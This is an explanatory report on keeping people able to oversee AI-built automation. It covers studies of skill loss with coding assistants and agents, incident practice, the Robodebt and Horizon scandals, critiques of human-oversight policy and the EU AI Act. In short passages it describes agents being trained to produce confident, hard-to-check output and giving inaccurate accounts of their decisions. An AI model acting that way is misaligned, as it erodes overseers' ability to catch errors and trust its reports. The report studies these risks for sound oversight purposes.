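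Bainbridge's argument is less worrying for an invoice workflow, because a company can usually stop the workflow and take a day to investigate, perhaps at the cost of a few late fees. The same isn't true of a booking system with customers waiting at the counter, as the car rental firms that used PocketOS discovered.

In another way, automation built by a model makes the problem worse. A clerk who asks a model for a workflow, or a new programmer who has always worked with agents, may never acquire the skills needed to take over, whereas Bainbridge's operators had such skills, though these could fade.

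### Learning a new skill with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from Anthropic's research programme, reports a randomised test of this. The 52 participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

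Participants with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The assistant did not make participants significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

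The gap was largest on debugging questions. Participants without AI had to resolve more errors, which probably taught them how the library fails. Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the participants who had the assistant by how they used it.

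| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
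| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The table is useful mainly as a source of ideas to test. The quiz also came right after a short task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last, or whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

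### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to current practice because it used a coding agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, with one of two randomly assigned tools. One was an agent that edited their files directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

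The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at all of it. For example, they had to say what a particular piece did or how the game would behave if that piece changed. Students who used an agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. Agent users did slightly better because they started with better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked. A company could easily misread such a result, because the programmer's next change succeeds and the loss of understanding doesn't show until a task comes up that the existing code does little to help with.

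Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. Even the first group scored below the average for chatbot users, so reading changes did not fully replace writing them. The two groups were small, with seven and six students respectively, and the first group also knew more to begin with.

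Neither experiment lasted longer than a couple of hours, but Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao interprets these contests as selecting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it to avoid practice. The study is observational, so other differences between the two groups could matter. Still, it points to the practical difficulty that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is learning.

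*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the wider research similarly. Experiments repeatedly find that AI help improves performance on the task at hand but leaves people's later unaided ability unchanged or lower, though the result depends a lot on how they use the help. These experiments don't prove that AI is eroding skills across whole professions, because companies' data on AI use don't measure what people can do without it.

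### Engineers who lose touch with their systems

Evidence from working engineers is weaker, but it covers responding to failures in live systems, which the experiments left out. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, argues that engineers whose AI tools investigated a service won't notice when something about it looks odd, as they would if they had investigated it themselves the week before. If the team also uses AI to summarise incidents and analyse logs, its members may know little about the system before an incident and learn little during it.

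InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion of what it calls the leftover principle, that automation leaves people with the unusual and ambiguous problems. The discussion draws on warnings from Uptime Labs, which sells practice incidents to engineering teams and so benefits from such warnings. In his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed applies Bainbridge's ideas to AI and argues that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. He uses stories of real incidents, which can show how this happens but not how often.

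Engineers could quickly lose practice at handling incidents. Suppose six engineers share 12 incidents a month, so each handles two. If an agent resolves 90% of them, 1.2 a month remain, and each engineer handles one about every five months, probably a hard one. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents in development for complex on-call work, so agents may take some of the hard incidents too. People would then face fewer emergencies but have even less practice for the ones agents can't resolve.

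Two vendor surveys suggest that many teams release code they don't fully understand. According to Stokel-Walker, engineering leaders in a survey for the debugging company Undo reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They also said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

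The 35% is an estimate by managers, who may not know what their engineers understand. It also has no baseline from before AI, when teams already released code that few of their members understood, especially if its author had left.

In the CodeRabbit survey that Kerner describes, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked how well they understood the AI code they reviewed, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

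### Whether the lost skills still matter

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broadest case for concern. It argues that companies and regulators rely on human oversight to make agents safe, but that using and supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and expertise oversight requires. Users must pursue their own goals while keeping up with the agent. They develop approval fatigue and gradually know less about the work.

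Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also affect the agents. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing such output, which would make errors harder to notice. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened.

One objection is that tools have always made some skills unnecessary. Few programmers can write the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and this has not made software worse. People also learned when to trust search engines, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

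The compiler comparison works only for some skills. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because the compiler follows exact rules and very rarely makes a mistake. A model has to interpret a request that may be ambiguous, and it can misread "amount owed" without any sign that something is wrong. So a company can safely let its staff forget how to write a loop in Python, but someone still has to know that a refund reduces what the company owes.

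A better reply is that AI can teach people about a system as well as run it. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 57 practitioners, users reported gains mainly in writing and understanding code, and AI also helped them document code for colleagues. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and neither survey tested what people could do without AI. But the reports are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's study, where participants who asked the assistant good questions had high quiz scores.

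An AI's explanation is least reliable when the AI has misunderstood the system. For example, an agent asked about the faulty refund routine might say that the condition "filters out invalid negative amounts". A person would probably accept that explanation unless they knew that refunds are recorded as negative amounts. AI can make expertise easier to acquire, but people need some expertise of their own to judge its explanations.

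### Skills that oversight needs

Shen and Tamkin consider debugging, reading code and understanding the underlying concepts more important for supervising AI than remembering exact syntax. The people responsible for a business workflow also need to know the business rules and how to manage without the workflow. They don't all need the same skills, and a company can test each skill directly.

| Skill | Who needs it | How to test it |
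|---|---|---|
| Working out the correct payment | Accounts clerk | Match ten invoices, including a refund, without seeing the workflow's answers |
| Tracing a wrong result to its cause | Programmer | Find a planted fault in a copy of the workflow without AI |
| Knowing which systems affect one another | Programmer and owner | Draw the connections from memory and compare them with the real ones |
| Managing without the workflow | Clerk and owner | Pay one day's urgent invoices with the workflow switched off |

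These tests are worth running because an owner who would fail one can still approve payments every day without anyone noticing a problem.

### Manual practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without AI. Their paper doesn't test this, but research on pilots suggests which parts of the work to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

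If office work is similar, a clerk who hasn't entered an invoice for a year will quickly remember how. The ability to judge whether an unusual invoice is correct may be harder to recover, so practice should concentrate on such decisions. A random sample will include few unusual cases, so somebody should add refunds, currency problems and missing receipts.

This practice can double as an audit if the clerk decides what to pay before seeing the workflow's answer. Any disagreement then means that either the workflow made a mistake or the clerk didn't know something. Deciding first also prevents the workflow's figure from influencing the clerk, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for approvals too.

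### Failure drills and incident duty

Airlines rehearse emergencies in simulators, and US rules now require their pilots to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. But rehearsals can become too familiar. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies from their regular training. They responded well when an emergency came as it did in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when it came as a surprise.

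Drills for the invoice workflow should therefore vary the fault and come without warning. One month the accounting system might stop responding, and another month a test copy of the workflow might pay every refund as if it were an invoice. The team should do some drills without AI, because during a real incident the model's provider may be down, or the agent may have caused the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, and recommended teaching general strategies as well as set responses. The general strategies for this workflow might include stopping payments first and comparing the ledger with the bank's records.

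Rotating incident duty keeps the same two experts from handling every emergency, but it spreads the available practice around without adding any. With one real incident per engineer every five months, rotation alone would leave everyone nearly as unprepared as before. The team could have the engineer on duty diagnose some routine incidents before seeing the agent's diagnosis, as long as the delay does no harm. It could also replay old incidents from the logs. None of these methods has the kind of evidence behind it that pilot training has, so a team should time its drills and see whether people improve.

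### Written explanations before acceptance

A team can require whoever submits an agent's change to write their own explanation of what it does, what could go wrong and how to undo it. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, no better than students who pasted in the task's requirements. The nine whose requests referred to specific parts of the code averaged 74%. With so few students, the differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that working something out teaches more than reading an explanation of it.

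The person can have a model write the text, so a reviewer can check the person's own understanding by asking one question that the text doesn't answer, such as "What happens if a supplier sends only a refund?" This takes a minute or two, which is too long for every small change but reasonable for one that affects payments.

### How many people should understand a system

Even a well-trained expert may be on holiday when the workflow fails. If each person who understands it is available 80% of the time, and their absences are independent, the chance that nobody is available is 20% with one person, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Absences often coincide, for example at Christmas, so the real chance with two or three people would be higher.

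Two people is a sensible minimum for a workflow that can stop safely for a day, and three for one that can't. At least two of them should have each skill in the table. Being listed in the inventory isn't enough for someone to count toward the minimum. Someone who passed the tests two years ago and has since only approved the workflow's payments should take them again.

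## Assigning responsibility for what an automation does

Someone can understand a workflow without having the power to change it. A clerk who notices that the refund routine overpays suppliers may only be able to reject payments one at a time, while the routine keeps miscalculating the rest. A person in charge can change the rule, stop the workflow or decide the company shouldn't use it at all.

Companies can easily mistake an approver for the person in charge, because both leave a name in the records. If a clerk had approved the $45,000 invoice, for example, the records would show the clerk's name, even though someone else had chosen what the approval screen displayed and left the old procurement limit in the procedure.

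### What responsibility requires

It is fair to hold someone responsible for an automation only if several conditions hold.

| Condition | In the invoice workflow | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The person can see the original invoice, the order and the rule that the workflow applied | The screen shows only a summary |
| Time | The workload leaves enough time to check each case | Approvals take a few seconds each |
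| Competence | The person can work out the correct payment unaided | Nobody has tested this since the workflow went live |
| Authority to refuse | The person can stop payments without a manager's permission | Refusals lead to complaints about delays |
| A way to object | Suppliers can reach someone who is able to correct a mistake | Suppliers get a demand with no calculation or contact |

Arithmetic can show whether a reviewer has enough time. A clerk who has to approve 400 invoices in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the clerk can check only 96 a day, and the company has to send fewer invoices for approval or assign more people.

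Objections matter because the people affected often know things the company doesn't. A supplier knows whether it sent a refund, even if the workflow lost the document.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody with authority acts on a known fault. The Department of Human Services used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

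By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office had only what employers reported, often as one figure for a whole year. When that figure differed from what the person had declared, the department told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given.

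Suppose somebody earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Their average income over the year is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits start to fall once income passes A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate A$350 of excess income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bill a person who owed nothing.

Staff had previously used the tax data only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online stage, had debts based on averages.

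Several people and bodies had a chance to stop the scheme. (The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, while Human Services made the payments.)

| Who | What they knew or found | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at Social Services, 2014 | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated falsely that the method of calculation would not change |
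| Two ministers, February 2015 | A briefing told them that the law would have to change | One of them approved further work, including on the law, but Cabinet then approved the scheme without a change |
| The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, 2017 | The 2014 legal advice contradicted newer advice | Officials gave an untrue explanation, and the Ombudsman's report didn't question whether averaging was legal |
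| Members of the appeals tribunal | An average alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases but ignored the reasoning, and the tribunal didn't publish these decisions |
| Outside solicitors, August 2018 | The law did not permit averaging | Social Services left their advice in draft and did not act on it |

The people who received the notices could not easily contest them. Officials left the responsible team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Recipients might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would average the income of many people who had never seen its letter.

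Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The commission blamed haste, officials' eagerness to deliver savings to ministers, and dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summed up the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop." To stop the false debts, that person would also have needed the authority to reject the averaging rule. Staff handled the cases by hand in the 2015 pilot and still relied on employers' figures when people didn't reply. A clerk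 who had to follow the rule would have raised the same false debts more slowly.

### Horizon

Britain's Post Office used figures from Horizon, a faulty computer system supplied by Fujitsu, as evidence of crimes. Horizon kept the accounts of local post offices. It sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for them. About 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

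In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chair, Williams, attributes the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon. The Post Office's leaders were in the best position to stop it. The Independent reports that the inquiry concluded they maintained that Horizon was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it both depended on Horizon and decided whether to use Horizon's figures in court.

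The courts could have demanded better evidence, but English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless something suggested otherwise. A subpostmaster therefore had to raise doubts about a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could fully inspect. The government owned the Post Office and could have questioned its managers. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the Post Office's culture and the government's role as shareholder among the inquiry's subjects.

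The Post Office Inquiry's full account of who was to blame has taken far longer than the Australian one. Its first volume covered the human impact and compensation. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the five volumes on the events and decisions were still some months from completion. The police are waiting for those volumes before recommending any charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

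### What would be different with a model

The same kind of failure could happen when a company tries to recover overpayments to suppliers. Suppose a model writes code that counts some refunds twice and wrongly calculates that a supplier owes $2,000. If the company deducts the money from the supplier's next bill without showing its calculation, the supplier has to prove a mistake in a system it can't see. The code would repeat the error for every supplier with similar refunds, just as Robodebt repeated the averaging.

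Fewer people may be involved when a language model writes the automation. Lawyers, ministers and a Cabinet considered Robodebt, and some of the lawyers correctly warned about it. A clerk can now get a working routine from a model in an afternoon, perhaps without anyone else looking at the rule it applies.

Another difficulty is that an agent deciding each case separately may treat two similar suppliers differently. The tribunal members could reject averaging once they understood it, but an agent may not follow a single rule that a reviewer could reject. Its later explanation of a decision may also be inaccurate.

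Models could also make careful checking affordable. Robodebt's expected savings depended on removing the staff who had examined files and contacted employers. An agent could do some of that work in every case, such as reading payslips to identify the weeks in which someone had no job. This would have helped only if the department wanted accurate results, since it already had legal advice that averages could be wrong.

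### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to such failures by requiring a person to oversee the computer's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that people must be free to use their own judgement, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

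Rules against solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy by having a person approve the system's outputs without checking them. Giving people real discretion doesn't reliably help either, because they tend to accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, in ways that increased racial disparities.

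None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely. They mostly require the overseer to be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify the output.

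Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to the people who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Amazon attributed its Cost Explorer outage to user error, which raises a similar question about who set the engineer's permissions.

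The evidence against human oversight has limits. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation can improve results. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the largest analysis of people working with AI mostly covers experiments that predate today's leading models and often used simple classifiers. Newer experiments aren't much more encouraging, though. People failed to fix most of the silent defects in a coding agent's work, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

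Many of Green's examples also concern predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A clerk can compare an invoice with the order and work out the right amount, so oversight should work better for invoices if the clerk has the documents and enough time.

Green argues that some systems would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers. For example, if a city shouldn't track its residents with facial recognition, correcting false matches doesn't solve the problem and may make the system harder to oppose.

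### Institutional oversight

Green proposes that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first publish a written case that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm and that their oversight improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments publish a report and the council votes.

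How much to automate would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much judgement the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow clear rules, such as whether an invoice matches its order. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people alone should decide. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and the agency could add an algorithm only if tests showed that it helped.

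Robodebt is a warning about this approach too. Officials got past the institutional checks of Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the tribunal by leaving out facts, giving false explanations or ignoring decisions. Green's procedure would have made that harder, because outsiders could have read the justification and asked how the department planned to calculate fortnightly income. But the procedure still depends on the department describing the system honestly.

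The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations with a similar aim, including publishing the rules behind automated decisions for experts to examine, giving people a clear way to seek a review, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian government accepted the proposals for a legal framework and an auditing body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Carney, a former tribunal member whose earlier article helped prompt the solicitors' advice of 2018, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals' rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

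A company can use a small version of Green's procedure. Before the invoice workflow goes live, its owner could write a page explaining why the rules are right and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. Someone outside the accounts department could then decide whether that is good enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main rule on human oversight is Article 14 of its AI Act. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand, override and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. According to the European Commission, the developer can build them into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people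 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Disputes over responsibility can arise. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes how the duty to counter automation bias is divided unevenly between a system's developers and its users. A developer can use a manual to warn about the bias, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

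The article covers AI systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and AI in products that come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

Most office and software automation, including the invoice workflow, falls outside both groups, however much money it handles. Article 14 could apply if the company used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

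The article may not cover fixed automation, even when its purpose is on the list. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, which simple arithmetic lacks. Robodebt decided who owed benefits back, but as Sun notes in IDM, it was not technically an AI system. A program written by a model could also fall outside the definition if it only follows set rules. A company that provides oversight only when the law requires it may therefore provide none for such a program.

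### The records a responsible person needs

Someone can answer for a workflow only if they can find out what happened. For the refund routine, the records should cover five things.

| Record | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| What someone asked for | The request, the rule on refunds and who supplied it | Whether the company gave the builder the wrong rule |
| What the model built | The exact code, along with the model and instructions used | Whether the code departed from the rule |
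| Which checks ran | Every test with its result, including failures | Whether anyone tested a refund |
| Who accepted it | The person's name, the evidence they saw and any objections | Whether they had a fair chance to notice the fault |
| What it did | Each payment with its inputs, the version that calculated it and any approval | Which suppliers the company paid wrongly, and by how much |

If an agent makes the decisions, the last record should include its trace, not just the agent's own account of its reasons.

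A company should record objections even when it rejects them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, within three months, an agency should either finalise draft legal advice or document its decision to leave the advice in draft, with reasons. Similarly, a company could require the owner to answer a programmer's question about refunds in writing before the routine goes live.

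The commission also wanted agencies to record the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data. For the invoice workflow, that record would include the reason for assuming that negative amounts were errors.

The company should keep these records for at least as long as it might try to reclaim money. If it asks a supplier to repay a sum from five years ago, it should be able to include the invoices, the refunds, the calculation and the name of someone who can cancel the demand.
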